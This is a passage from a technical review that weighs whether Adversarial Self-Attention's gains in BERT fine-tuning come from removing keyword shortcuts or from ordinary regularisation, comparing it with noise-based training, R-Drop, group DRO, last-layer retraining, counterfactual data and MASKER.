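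Adversarial training on attention with unlabelled text raised the F1 score on SST from 79.27 with plain training to 83.18, and on IMDB from 88.77 to 92.48. The same kind of training on word embeddings, with the same unlabelled text, achieved almost all of this improvement, reaching 83.04 and 92.21. The advantage of attention was larger on MultiNLI, where it scored 61.07 against 60.43 for word embeddings.

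In this second study, Kitada and Iyatomi also measured how well the most-attended words matched the passages that annotators had marked in film reviews as justifying each label. Perturbing attention raised the F1 score for individual words from 0.097 with plain training to 0.126, and the difference-based version raised it to 0.128. Training on embeddings gave 0.100, and a BERT-based system that had learned from the annotators' markings scored 0.145. Attention thus moved towards words that people consider relevant, although the overlap remained low.

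The correlation with gradient-based importance is less clear in the second study. It reports a correlation of 0.852 on SST for the plainly trained model, while the first study reported 0.652. The higher figure matches the one for the simpler adversarial method, and the plain model's figures for IMDB and AG News, a set of news articles, are the same in both studies, which suggests a copying error. If the higher figure is right, the simpler method did not change the correlation on SST.

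The two studies show that training against perturbed attention can help a network simpler than a Transformer on ordinary test data, which makes ASA's gains on the same kind of data more believable. Neither study tested whether a model still works when a keyword no longer predicts the label, and both left Transformers and BERT to future work.

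## The case that the gains are ordinary regularisation

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step, is a common example. ASA may simply be another. On this view, almost any disturbance will help if a consistency loss trains the model to keep its prediction steady, and it matters little whether the disturbance is adversarial or random. Kitada and Iyatomi's results had already suggested this, since random changes to attention did nearly as well as adversarial ones.

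### Replacing the adversary with noise

The dispute began with embedding-level adversarial training. *FreeLB* (2019), which searches for a perturbation over several gradient steps, trains the model on the perturbations from every step, not just the last. SMART, a method from the same year, looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction. Leaving out its other parts, it minimises

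L(θ) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (D[p, p_δ] + D[p_δ, p])

where L is the ordinary loss, p is the prediction on the plain input, p_δ is the prediction on the perturbed one and λ is a weight. The second term is a consistency loss, so SMART resembles ASA with word embeddings in place of attention links.

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, kept this loss but replaced the search for the worst δ with random noise added to the embeddings. By their count, FreeLB and SMART take at least twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, while their method, R3F, takes a third more.

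A short calculation shows why noise might be enough. Take a task with two labels, let p be the probability of "positive", and let g be the gradient of the model's output score with respect to the embeddings. A small change z moves the score by about g·z, and the divergence between the two predictions is then roughly ½p(1 − p)(g·z)². An adversary limited to length ε points z along g, while random noise has an independent value of variance σ² in each entry. The resulting penalties are

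- adversary: ½p(1 − p) · ε²‖g‖²
- random noise, on average: ½p(1 − p) · σ²‖g‖²

Both penalise the model's sensitivity to its input and differ only by a constant that a larger λ can make up. The approximation holds only for small changes. Hiding an attention link can be a large change, so the argument applies better to FreeLB and SMART than to ASA.

Aghajanyan and colleagues tested R3F on RoBERTa-large. The table gives development-set scores for three tasks, including CoLA, in which a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The R3F scores are the best of ten runs, and the FreeLB and SMART scores come from earlier publications.

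| Fine-tuning method | QQP | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
| Ordinary, longer and with a corrected optimiser | 92.2 | 69.4 | 96.9 |
| FreeLB | 92.6 | 71.1 | 96.7 |
| SMART | 92.4 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| R3F | 92.4 | 71.2 | 97.0 |

R3F scored within a few tenths of a point of the adversarial methods on these tasks and tied with SMART on MultiNLI at 91.1. But the best of ten runs overstates typical performance, and R3F's median on SST-2 was 96.2, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Better ordinary training, without any perturbation, also equalled SMART's score on SST-2.

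R3F's noise had a scale of only 0.00001, and fine-tuning also used dropout at a rate of 10%. If the two passes used different dropout masks, as is usual, then dropout probably caused most of the difference between their predictions. R3F would then in effect be training the model to give consistent predictions under dropout.

### Dropout and masked words

*R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does this deliberately. It passes each input through the network twice, with different units switched off each time. The loss is the cross-entropy of both predictions plus a weight α times the average of the two KL divergences between them. With the probabilities from the earlier KL example, 0.9 and 0.6, the consistency term is 0.27α. The method uses no adversary and no attention mask beyond what dropout already does.

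R-Drop raised BERT-base's average over eight tasks from 82.85 to 84.06, a gain of 1.21 points. ASA's gain over seven tasks was 1.2 points. The two sets of experiments share five tasks.

| Gain for BERT-base | R-Drop | ASA |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| MultiNLI | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| QNLI | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| QQP | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| STS-B | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The comparison is rough because Liang and colleagues used development sets and chose α separately for each task, whereas the ASA scores for these tasks come from test sets. The two papers also measure performance on QQP and STS-B differently. Still, a method that does not identify important links achieved gains of about the same size on ordinary benchmarks.

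Liang and colleagues explain the gain without reference to keywords. Dropout trains many reduced versions of a network, but people use the full one at test time. They prove for a linear model that if the reduced versions' predictions diverge by at most ε on average, their average loss differs from the full model's by at most a constant times √ε. The proof doesn't cover BERT, but it gives a possible reason for the improvement that would apply to any task, with or without shortcuts.

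Noise can also help without a consistency loss. In *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025) replaced random input tokens with a mask token during training. They used a multilingual BERT and two small generative models, on text that mixed two languages within a sentence. Masking 10% of tokens raised F1 scores for sentiment by 1.2 to 4.8 points. They also trained models to identify the language of each word in Spanish-English text and tested them on Nepali-English text. Masking raised this out-of-distribution score by about two points for two of the models and hardly at all for the third.

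These gains are less certain than they look, because Xu and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied between runs. Multilingual BERT's sentiment score also rose and fell by about a point as the masking rate increased, with no clear pattern. Random masking made the models worse at labelling parts of speech, which depends heavily on the identity of each word.

### Random masks in ASA's own experiments

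The best test of this view is to keep ASA's training procedure but mask attention links at random. Wu and colleagues ran this comparison on three datasets, but their results for random masks differ greatly between two versions of the paper. Version 2 of the preprint, from January 2023, used a masking probability of 0.1, while the published version reports the better result from 0.05 and 0.1.

| Training method for BERT-base | PAWS-QQP | HellaSwag | WNUT-17 |
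|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.7 | 39.7 | 47.8 |
| Random masks, version 2 | 71.8 | 36.5 | 26.2 |
| Random masks, published version | 86.1 | 40.5 | 48.2 |
| ASA | 87.7 | 40.8 | 49.8 |

In the published version, random masks gain 4.4 points on PAWS-QQP, or 73% of ASA's 6.0-point gain. The share is also 73% on HellaSwag (0.8 of 1.1 points), but only 20% on WNUT-17 (0.4 of 2.0).

We can compare the remaining gaps between ASA and random masking with the variation between runs. Over five runs, ASA's scores had spreads of about 1.5 points on PAWS-QQP, 0.3 on HellaSwag and 0.7 on WNUT-17. If these are standard deviations and random masking varies as much, the gaps are 1.7, 1.8 and 3.7 standard errors. By the rule of thumb used earlier, only the gap on WNUT-17 is large enough to take seriously. ASA's lead on all three datasets is some evidence in its favour, but its leads on PAWS-QQP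 and HellaSwag could be chance.

WNUT-17 is therefore the best evidence that the adversary matters. Its task is finding names, which requires a label for every word. Wu and colleagues observed that the adversary hid more links here than on sentiment or similarity tasks, and they attribute this to important words being scattered across the sentence. Random masks may do badly because they are as likely to remove the few links that identify a name as any other links, but this wouldn't explain why deliberately hiding influential links does better.

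The difference between the versions is larger than any of ASA's gains. From version 2 to the published version, the reported scores for random masking rose by 14.3 points on PAWS-QQP, 4.0 on HellaSwag and 22.0 on WNUT-17. The version 2 results suggest that random masks are harmful, as Wu and colleagues concluded, whereas the published results suggest that they provide most of the benefit on two of the three datasets.

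The cause of the change is unclear. A lower masking probability may have helped, but the loss may also have changed. The published version specifies that random masking used both the task loss and the consistency loss, while the main text of version 2 doesn't specify a loss for random masking. If the earlier runs lacked the consistency loss, adding it could account for much of the improvement, as the regularisation view predicts.

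Version 2 includes two other comparisons. The first added Gaussian noise to the attention scores, which disturbs every link slightly and hides none. It raised the PAWS-QQP score to 84.8, about half of ASA's gain. The second used random masks that hid about as many links at each step as ASA had. It scored 82.0 on PAWS-QQP, 38.3 on HellaSwag and 45.7 on WNUT-17, well below ASA on all three. This would be strong evidence that the choice of links matters if we knew that both methods had used the same loss.

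### The missing control

Even the published comparison can't separate the effect of masking attention from that of the consistency loss, because random masks and ASA use both. The missing control is a model with the consistency loss but no attention mask, trained on two ordinary passes that differ only in their dropout. This would be close to R-Drop. A full comparison would have four stages:

1. Plain fine-tuning gives the baseline.
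2. Adding the consistency loss between two ordinary passes shows what steady predictions contribute.
3. Adding random masks to one of the passes shows what disturbing attention contributes.
4. Letting the adversary choose the masks shows what its search contributes.

Wu and colleagues report the first, third and fourth, but not the second. If the second scored around 86 on PAWS-QQP, attention masks of any kind would contribute little there. If it stayed near 82, the masks would account for most of the gain, although it would still be doubtful whether they needed to be adversarial. Settings should also be searched equally thoroughly at each stage. Random masking was tried at two probabilities, and an intermediate or lower value might have narrowed the gap further.

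Wu and colleagues reply that the choice of links to mask matters. In the published comparison, their worst-case masks beat both random masks and masks that hide the links with the largest attention weights. The second result bears on a different objection, that the adversary is only a computationally intensive way to hide whatever the model attends to most. A link can have a large weight but little influence, for instance if its value vector hardly affects the label, and an adversary guided by the prediction can leave such a link unmasked.

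They also accept that adversarial training on word embeddings sometimes does no better than adding noise, as Aghajanyan and colleagues found. They suspect that searching for perturbations works poorly in embedding space, and they found that perturbing the embeddings hardly changes the attention maps. An attack on attention might therefore succeed where one on embeddings fails.

The small-noise calculation leaves out a further argument for adversarial masks. In "a smile on your face", five links lead to "smile" in each layer, counting the one from the word to itself. A random mask with probability 0.1 hides each link in a tenth of all passes, so it trains the model on the same disturbance as the adversary, though less often. But it hides all five together about once in 100,000 passes, while an adversary can learn to do so regularly. If a model can get around one missing link by using another,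 only the coordinated mask does much to discourage it from using the word.

### Comparing ASA with FreeLB and SMART

In Wu and colleagues' own comparison, ASA scores lower than both FreeLB and SMART on MultiNLI but higher than both on PAWS-QQP and HellaSwag. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which has the same lead author, covers a wider range of tasks. It reports scores for BERT-base fine-tuned with basic embedding-level adversarial training, FreeLB, SMART and a new method called CreAT. The table gives each method's gain over the plain BERT score in the same paper, with ASA's gains taken from its own paper.

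| Method | MultiNLI | WNUT-17 | DREAM | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| SMART | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Basic adversarial training | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | −3.4 |
| CreAT | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| ASA | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

On MultiNLI, every method gains about a point, as we would expect if they all regularise the model in much the same way. They differ more on the other tasks. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school exams, the first three methods scored 2.0 to 2.5 points below plain BERT, while CreAT scored 2.7 above it. General regularisation can't easily explain why similar methods help on one task and hurt on another.

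Tuning could explain some of ASA's gains. FreeLB scored 36.6 on HellaSwag with one step size and 39.8 with another, a difference nearly three times ASA's gain on that dataset. As with the random masks, a poorly tuned competitor can make a new method look much better than it is.

### When an adversary acts like random noise

Wu, Liu and colleagues also tried to explain why adversarial training helps on only some tasks. They divided the model into an encoder (the Transformer layers) and a classifier (the output layer). During the first fifth of training, they measured how much a perturbation raised the loss and how similar the encoder's output vectors were with and without the perturbation.

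Wu, Liu and colleagues found that basic adversarial training raised the loss more than random noise did on all four tasks they examined. On SST-2 and MultiNLI it also changed the encoder's vectors considerably, and accuracy improved by 1.2 and 0.9 points. On HellaSwag it changed the vectors no more than random noise did, and on DREAM only slightly more. On these last two tasks, the adversary had found perturbations that fooled the classifier but barely affected the encoder. The researchers conclude that in such cases adversarial training can degenerate into training with random perturbations, or do worse.

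CreAT changes what the adversary looks for. It chooses δ to maximise

D[y, p(y | x + δ, θ)] − τ · S[h(x, θ), h(x + δ, θ)]

where h is the encoder's output, S is the cosine similarity between two vectors, and τ sets how much the adversary concentrates on the encoder (it is unrelated to the τ in ASA). With τ = 0, the method is the basic form of adversarial training. Adding the second term raised the average over five harder tasks from 55.5 to 58.3, while plain BERT scored 56.3.

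This is better evidence than the correlation across four tasks, because only the adversary's goal changed. It counts against the strong claim that an adversary never adds anything. But it supports a weaker regularisation view, that many adversaries in practice do little more than supply noise and that a higher training loss does not prove otherwise.

Whether ASA's adversary degenerates in this way is an open question. In fine-tuning, its objective depends only on the prediction, as SMART's does. But its masks act inside every layer of the encoder, so it can only change the classifier's prediction by changing the encoder's output. Comparing how much ASA's masks and random masks change that output would show how different the two disturbances are.

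### What adversarial fine-tuning changes in BERT

Accuracy scores may also miss part of what an adversary does. *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang, 2021) compared ordinary fine-tuning with embedding-level adversarial training on four classification tasks. The two kinds of model had almost the same accuracy on normal text. Shuffling the words in each sentence reduced accuracy on film-review sentiment to 71.3% for the ordinary model and 68.6% for the adversarial one. On classifying sentences as subjective or objective, it reduced accuracy to 81.2% and 72.6%. Shuffling would not affect a model that only counted words, so the adversarial models seem to have relied more on word order.

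Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning lets a small set of words dominate the representation of a sentence, especially sentiment words in the film reviews. Adversarial training reduced their influence. This is close to what ASA is meant to achieve, but the adversary acted on embeddings, not directly on attention. Regularisation and reduced dependence on keywords may therefore be, at least in part, the same effect.

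Their largest result should be read with some caution. After fine-tuning on news articles, the ordinary model chose the right form of a pronoun, such as "himself" or "themselves", in 65.0% of test sentences, and the adversarial model did so in 90.7%. But the researchers had used the same collection of grammar tests to choose the size of the perturbation. On a second collection, the ordinary model scored 95.0% and the adversarial model 98.1%. They also fine-tuned each model only once, although they averaged over its ten best checkpoints.

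The strength of the adversary's search seems to have mattered. On all four tasks, models trained with a 20-step adversary were more sensitive to word order than models trained with a single-step one. On film reviews, the single-step models were no more sensitive than models given ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that the adversary does more than add noise, but the study included no model trained with random perturbations.

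Aghajanyan and colleagues provide some of that comparison. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on its output for each of six other tasks. A low score meant fine-tuning had discarded general information from pre-training, a loss they call representational collapse. Ordinary fine-tuning did worst on every task. The best results came from R3F or a variant that also limits how sharply the classifier can respond, and both consistently beat SMART. Random perturbations can therefore preserve more of what BERT-style models learn in pre-training, but the experiment didn't measure how strongly single words influenced the predictions.

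## The case for changing the data or the training loss instead

ASA and random masking both disturb a model while it trains on unchanged data. According to the third view, we can't rely on any such disturbance to remove a shortcut. If a spurious feature and a relevant one predict the label equally well in training, we can't tell from those data alone which is spurious. A remedy then needs outside information, such as a list of suspect words or new examples, or an explicit assumption about which features to trust.

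### What the training data cannot reveal

Suppose we collect equal numbers of film reviews from two websites, and half the reviews on each site are positive. Every review contains one opinion word, "masterpiece" or "dull", and one name, "Spielberg" or "Seagal". The opinion word matches the label in 85% of reviews on both sites, while the name matches it in 80% on one site and 90% on the other. Within each site, whether the opinion word matches is independent of whether the name does.

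If we mix the reviews and discard the record of which site each came from, the word and the name each match the label 85% of the time. Both match in 72.25% of reviews, only the word in 12.75%, only the name in 12.75%, and neither in 2.25%. These figures stay the same if we swap the word and the name, so no calculation on the mixed data can show which feature is reliable. If we keep the record of sites, we can see that only the name's correlation with the label varies from site to site.

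*ZIN* (2022) proves a general version of this. When data come from several environments, such as the two websites, another process could always produce the same mixed distribution with the reliable and spurious features swapped. In one of its demonstrations, a handwritten digit's colour is reliable and its shape is spurious, the reverse of Pezeshki and colleagues' test.

Knowing the environments helps only if the spurious correlations differ between them. If the name matched the label in 85% of reviews on both sites, knowing which site each review came from would not help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that too little diversity between environments makes it statistically impossible to recover the reliable features. Its main condition is that every spurious component must show up in some difference between environments, which is harder to meet as the number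 of spurious features grows.

This argument applies fully only to a learner with no prior preference between the features. BERT was pre-trained on a great deal of text, which may make "masterpiece" easier to use as a sign of praise than "Spielberg". Real datasets also usually contain some counterexamples. ASA could therefore still succeed, but only by relying on something beyond the labels, such as pre-training or the assumption that evidence from the whole sentence is more reliable than evidence from a few words.

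Some methods rest on an explicit assumption. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) starts from a reference model and divides the training data so that the relationship between that model's predictions and the label differs as much as possible from group to group. This works best if the reference model relies only on the spurious feature, as an ordinary classifier nearly did on coloured digits. If it uses a mixture of features, the groups may still be useful, but this isn't guaranteed.

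### Training alongside a biased model

Another approach is to build the shortcut into a separate helper model, so that the main model gains nothing by learning it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, do this with a product of experts. They first train a simple helper on the biased features alone. They then train the main model on the combined prediction

p̂ = Softmax(log p + log b)

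where p holds the main model's probabilities for the labels and b the helper's. This multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results to sum to 1. Training changes only the main model, and testing uses p alone.

In a hypothetical set of inference pairs, each premise contains every word of its hypothesis. Of these pairs, 80% are entailments, 10% are neutral and 10% are contradictions, and the helper gives the labels these same probabilities for every pair. The table compares a main model that gives the three labels equal probability with one that copies the shortcut.

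| Main model's probability of entailment | Combined probability | Loss on an entailed pair | Loss on any other pair | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (undecided) | 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.30 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 (copies the shortcut) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 4.19 | 0.86 |

In ordinary training, copying the shortcut would lower the main model's average loss from 1.10 to 0.64, but with the helper, copying it raises the loss from 0.64 to 0.86. The main model can then lower its loss only by learning something the helper has not learned.

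For HANS, the test of word-matching shortcuts, Clark and colleagues gave the helper five measures of how closely the two sentences' words match. The product of experts raised BERT-base's HANS score from 62.4% to 67.9% and lowered its MultiNLI accuracy from 84.2% to 83.0%. Reweighting, a simpler method that weights each example by 1 minus the helper's probability for the correct label, reached 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MultiNLI. Scores varied a lot between runs, so these results aren't good evidence that reweighting is better.

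The product formula assumes that, for a given label, the biased features are independent of everything else in the example. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption in a synthetic dataset, where one added token suggested the label and another signalled when that suggestion was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the helper's prediction in the unreliable cases. When used alone on those cases, it gave the suggested label an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model, so it had replaced the shortcut with a bias against that label.

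### Protecting the worst group

Group-robust optimisation, or group DRO, needs no helper, but someone has to sort the training data into groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MultiNLI into six, one for each combination of the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word. Instead of the average loss over all examples, training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

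min over θ of max over g of the average loss in group g

The smallest group, entailed pairs with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, or 0.7%. Suppose the loss is 2.0 in this group and 0.3 in the others. Halving the small group's loss would lower the overall average, which ordinary training minimizes, by only 0.007. The same change would lower the group-robust objective from 2.0 to 1.0.

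Changing the objective had almost no effect when Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT until it fitted nearly all its training data. Even the worst group had 99% training accuracy, so the new objective had little loss left to reduce. Test accuracy on the worst group was 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training. Stopping earlier raised worst-group test accuracy with the new objective to 77.7%. Average accuracy was then 81.4%, compared with 82.8% for ordinary training stopped early.

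Early stopping is a form of regularisation, so this experiment is also relevant to the second view of ASA. With ordinary training, stopping early raised worst-group accuracy only from 65.7% to 66.0%. The large gain required both regularisation and a loss that gave priority to the rare groups. Other regularisers may behave differently, but a method can evidently reduce overfitting while barely reducing a model's reliance on a shortcut.

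### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that much of the problem lies in the output layer. They train a model normally, then replace that layer with a new one fitted to a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

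In an invented example, BERT's final CLS vector has one entry for the director's name and one for the opinion expressed. A negative review of a Spielberg film has +1 in the first and −1 in the second. If the old output layer has weights of 3 and 1, the score is 3 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 for "positive". The name doesn't predict the label in the balanced data, so the new layer trained on that data might learn weights of 0.2 and 2. The score is then 0.2 − 2 = −1.8, and the probability falls to 0.14.

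This can work only if the network has already learned the relevant feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds that matched the type of bird in 95% of training examples. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 73.8% on ordinary test pictures but 93.7% on pictures without the background. When the background matched in every training example, the two figures were 38.4% and 94%. The networks had learned to recognise birds but gave too much weight to the background.

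These networks had outside information from pre-training on a large image collection. In tests without pre-training, the relevant feature could often still be recovered from the network's final vectors, even when the classifier got every example in its worst group wrong. This qualifies the work of Shah and colleagues, who measured only which features affected the networks' predictions. Recovery was poor when the spurious feature predicted every training label and the relevant one was much harder to learn.

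The next table, from Kirichenko and colleagues, compares the methods on two text datasets. It includes Just Train Twice, which trains one model to find likely counterexamples, then gives them more weight when training a second. All the text models are BERT.

| Method | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
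| Just Train Twice | 72.6 | 78.6 | 69.3 | 91.1 |
| Group-robust optimisation | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |

All three remedies raise worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by about 14 points but lower average accuracy. Retraining the last layer lowers average accuracy by less than a point on MultiNLI but by almost five points on CivilComments.

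### Adding or rewriting examples

Counterfactual data provide the missing information as new training examples. To make one, a person or program changes an existing example just enough to change its label but leaves the suspected cue in place. For instance, "a smile on your face" could become "never a smile on your face". Such examples are the kind of counterexample that Tu and colleagues found important for pre-trained models.

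*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) used a language model to generate counterfactual examples for SNLI. In that study, ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT, scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone, compared with about 33% for guessing.

To find the cues, Román Jaimes scored each two-word phrase w for each label l by

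log(count(w, l)) × log(P(l | w) / P(l))

The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in hypotheses labeled "contradiction", and scores about 8.2. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, but only 42% of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions, so it scores about 2.2. A standard measure, which uses the raw count where this score uses its logarithm, ranked "in the" first.

GPT-5-mini then rewrote premises so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it edited a premise about two boys on a trampoline to put them indoors, which turned an entailment into a contradiction. Each new pair was kept only if two language models accepted it. In the resulting validation set, exactly half of the examples containing "nobody is" were labeled "contradiction".

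Fine-tuning on these pairs alone lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Román Jaimes therefore combined 14,631 original examples and their 14,631 counterfactuals with 29,262 other SNLI examples, drawing a different set of these other examples on each pass through the data. This balanced sampling kept ordinary accuracy at 88.4%. Consistency, the share of test pairs in which the model labels both the original and the edited version correctly, rose from 63.5% to 81.0%.

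The gain of 17.5 points is too large to be chance on 468 test pairs, but the test data closely resembles the training data because the same procedure generated both, starting from the highest-scoring phrases. The procedure also never produced a counterfactual with the label "neutral", so part of the gain may come from learning to choose that label less often on edited premises. A gain on HANS, or on cues that the procedure had not targeted, would be better evidence that the model had learned to compare the two sentences.

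*RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) rewrites examples without changing their labels. It represents each sentence by a vector that combines the positions of its words with their TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in that sentence but rare in the others. A sentence's shortcut score is 1 minus its average cosine similarity to sentences with a different label. GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrites the highest-scoring sentences, and a second query checks that each rewrite still fits its label. The lowest-scoring rewrite that passes this check replaces the original if it scores lower than the original. The process then repeats.

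In FEVER, a model checks claims against Wikipedia passages, and claims containing a negation tend to be labeled "refutes". RAZOR raised BERT's accuracy on an adversarial version of the test from 64.1% to 66.7% and on the ordinary test from 87.9% to 88.7%. It also raised the accuracy of BERT models trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI from 70.2% to 74.1%. The reported spreads are about 2 points for RAZOR's adversarial score and 3 for its MultiNLI score, so these gains are less certain than the counterfactual study's. According to the abstract, RAZOR also halved bias-related terms, while the paper's analysis found 36.2% fewer negations.

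RAZOR needs no list of cues, but it assumes that sentences with different labels should look alike in word frequency and position. In film reviews, it could therefore rewrite "masterpiece" as readily as "Spielberg". It also brings in outside information through GPT-3.5-Turbo, which must be able to rephrase a claim without changing whether the evidence supports it.

### MASKER's treatment of keywords

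*MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) is the closest rival to ASA on keywords. It changes the training loss but, like ASA, doesn't need a person to name the cues. It first fine-tunes a model as usual, then adds up how much attention the model's summary of each document gives to every word across the training set. The words with the highest totals become the keywords, ten for each label, so a sentiment classifier has 20. Moon and colleagues also tried choosing keywords by TF-IDF, but on product reviews this picked uninformative words such as "305", whereas attention picked words such as "watch".

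MASKER then trains a model with two additional losses:

- *Masked keyword reconstruction* replaces each keyword with the mask token half the time and trains the model to predict the missing word. For "a smile on your face", the model has to recover "smile" from the other four words. If it gives "smile" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61.
- *Masked entropy regularisation* keeps the keywords but hides each of the other words with probability 0.9. The model should then be unsure of the label, so the loss is the KL divergence from equal probabilities to its prediction. If the model sees only "smile" and gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.51. At 0.5 it would be zero.

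The second loss discourages the model from relying on a keyword alone. It hides the words around the keyword, whereas ASA hides links to the keyword. Moon and colleagues also tried training the model to predict the label from text with its keywords masked, which is closer to ASA, and found that this worked less well than reconstruction.

The MASKER paper tested its method by training BERT on one kind of review and testing it on another. IMDB and SST-2 contain film reviews, and Fine Food contains food product reviews. The random-word columns show versions that used only one of MASKER's two losses and picked the keywords at random.

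| Trained on | Tested on | Plain BERT | Random words, reconstruction | Random words, entropy | MASKER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | SST-2 | 85.9 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| IMDB | Fine Food | 92.9 | 90.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 85.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.4 |
| SST-2 | Fine Food | 87.6 | 78.0 | 85.9 | 89.2 |
| Fine Food | SST-2 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Fine Food | IMDB | 77.3 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 85.6 |
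| Average | | 82.8 | 84.3 | 85.7 | 87.5 |

MASKER improved all six results, and accuracy on the original kind of review stayed within 0.2 points of plain BERT's. The largest gain was from 67.6% to 80.0%, for a model trained on food reviews and tested on SST-2. (The paper's text gives the starting point as 75.6%, but that was the score with keyword reconstruction alone.)

Random words reached 78.8% and 79.5%, so most of this largest gain did not depend on finding keywords. Averaged over all six tests, attention-based keywords did better than random words with reconstruction alone (85.4% against 84.3%) but worse with the entropy loss alone (84.7% against 85.7%). Moon and colleagues did not report random words with both losses, so we can't tell how much of MASKER's final advantage comes from its choice of words. The same question applies to ASA's choice of attention masks over random ones.

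Keyword choice seems to matter more for out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising that a text belongs to none of the classes in the training data. Moon and colleagues trained BERT on a quarter of the product categories in a set of Amazon reviews and tested whether it could detect reviews from the other categories. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, BERT scored 80.6 with the same type of output layer as MASKER. With random words as keywords, it scored 80.5 using the reconstruction loss and 81.5 using the entropy loss. With attention-based keywords, it scored 83.3 using reconstruction, 82.6 using entropy and 85.5 using both.

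These tests don't isolate reliance on keywords. Moving from food to films changes the vocabulary, topics and writing style at once, and no test reverses the correlation between a chosen word and the label. BERT with MASKER also trained for six to eight passes through the data, while plain BERT trained for three or four. Moon and colleagues say they trained all models to convergence, but Tu and colleagues found that robustness can keep improving after ordinary accuracy has levelled off.

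### The need to know the cue

Methods that use outside information are limited by its quality. Group-robust optimisation needs group labels for every training example. Last-layer retraining needs them only for a smaller balanced set, and Just Train Twice needs them only to choose its settings. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that almost every method in this field uses group-labelled data for tuning, even if it doesn't train on that data.

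A program can mark which sentences contain "never", but marking sarcasm or which groups a comment refers to may require human judgement. The number of groups of examples also grows quickly as cues are added. Ten cues, each present or absent, and three labels make 3,072 groups. MultiNLI's 206,175 training examples would average 67 per group, and many groups would be empty. Researchers can balance one cue at a time instead, but this doesn't control how the cues combine.

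Balancing one cue can also leave others in place or create new ones. Yang and colleagues tested CrossAug, which adds claims and evidence with altered meanings to FEVER. It raised BERT's accuracy from 87.9% to 90.3% on the ordinary test but lowered it from 64.1% to 63.6% on the adversarial one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the generated pairs may contain new shortcuts. Counterfactuals written by a language model could also introduce shortcuts if the model's edits have a recognisable style.

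A biased helper has the opposite problem of removing too much. Clark and colleagues note that a product of experts gives the main model less to learn from any example that the helper already gets right, which effectively shrinks the training set. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the hand-designed helper with a weak general-purpose model, so nobody has to specify the bias. This improved results on the HANS pairs without entailment. In question answering, however, combining the product loss with ordinary cross-entropy worked better than the product loss alone, even out of distribution, perhaps because the weak model had also learned useful information.

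Moon and colleagues found something similar when they applied a helper-based method to keywords in reviews. Accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.5% to 90.3% for BERT models trained on SST-2, but hardly changed for models trained on food reviews (67.8% compared with 67.6%). Their explanation is that keywords are often useful, so a model trained to ignore them loses information about sentiment.

A developer can apply ASA to a new dataset without a list of cues, group labels, a biased helper model or a language model to rewrite the text. Its adversary can pick different links in each sentence, including links to words that nobody suspects, whereas MASKER uses one fixed list of keywords. ASA also raised average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, while most methods that target a known shortcut lowered it.

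However, a model that stops using a predictive cue should lose some ordinary accuracy unless it learns an equally good feature to replace it. ASA's higher accuracy could mean that BERT learned such features, or that it kept its shortcuts and improved in other ways. Wu and colleagues used ten datasets, which don't include HANS or CivilComments, and reported only an overall score for MultiNLI. A direct comparison would need to measure ASA's accuracy on the small groups where the cue and the label disagree.

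## Does the adversary find spurious words or merely useful ones?

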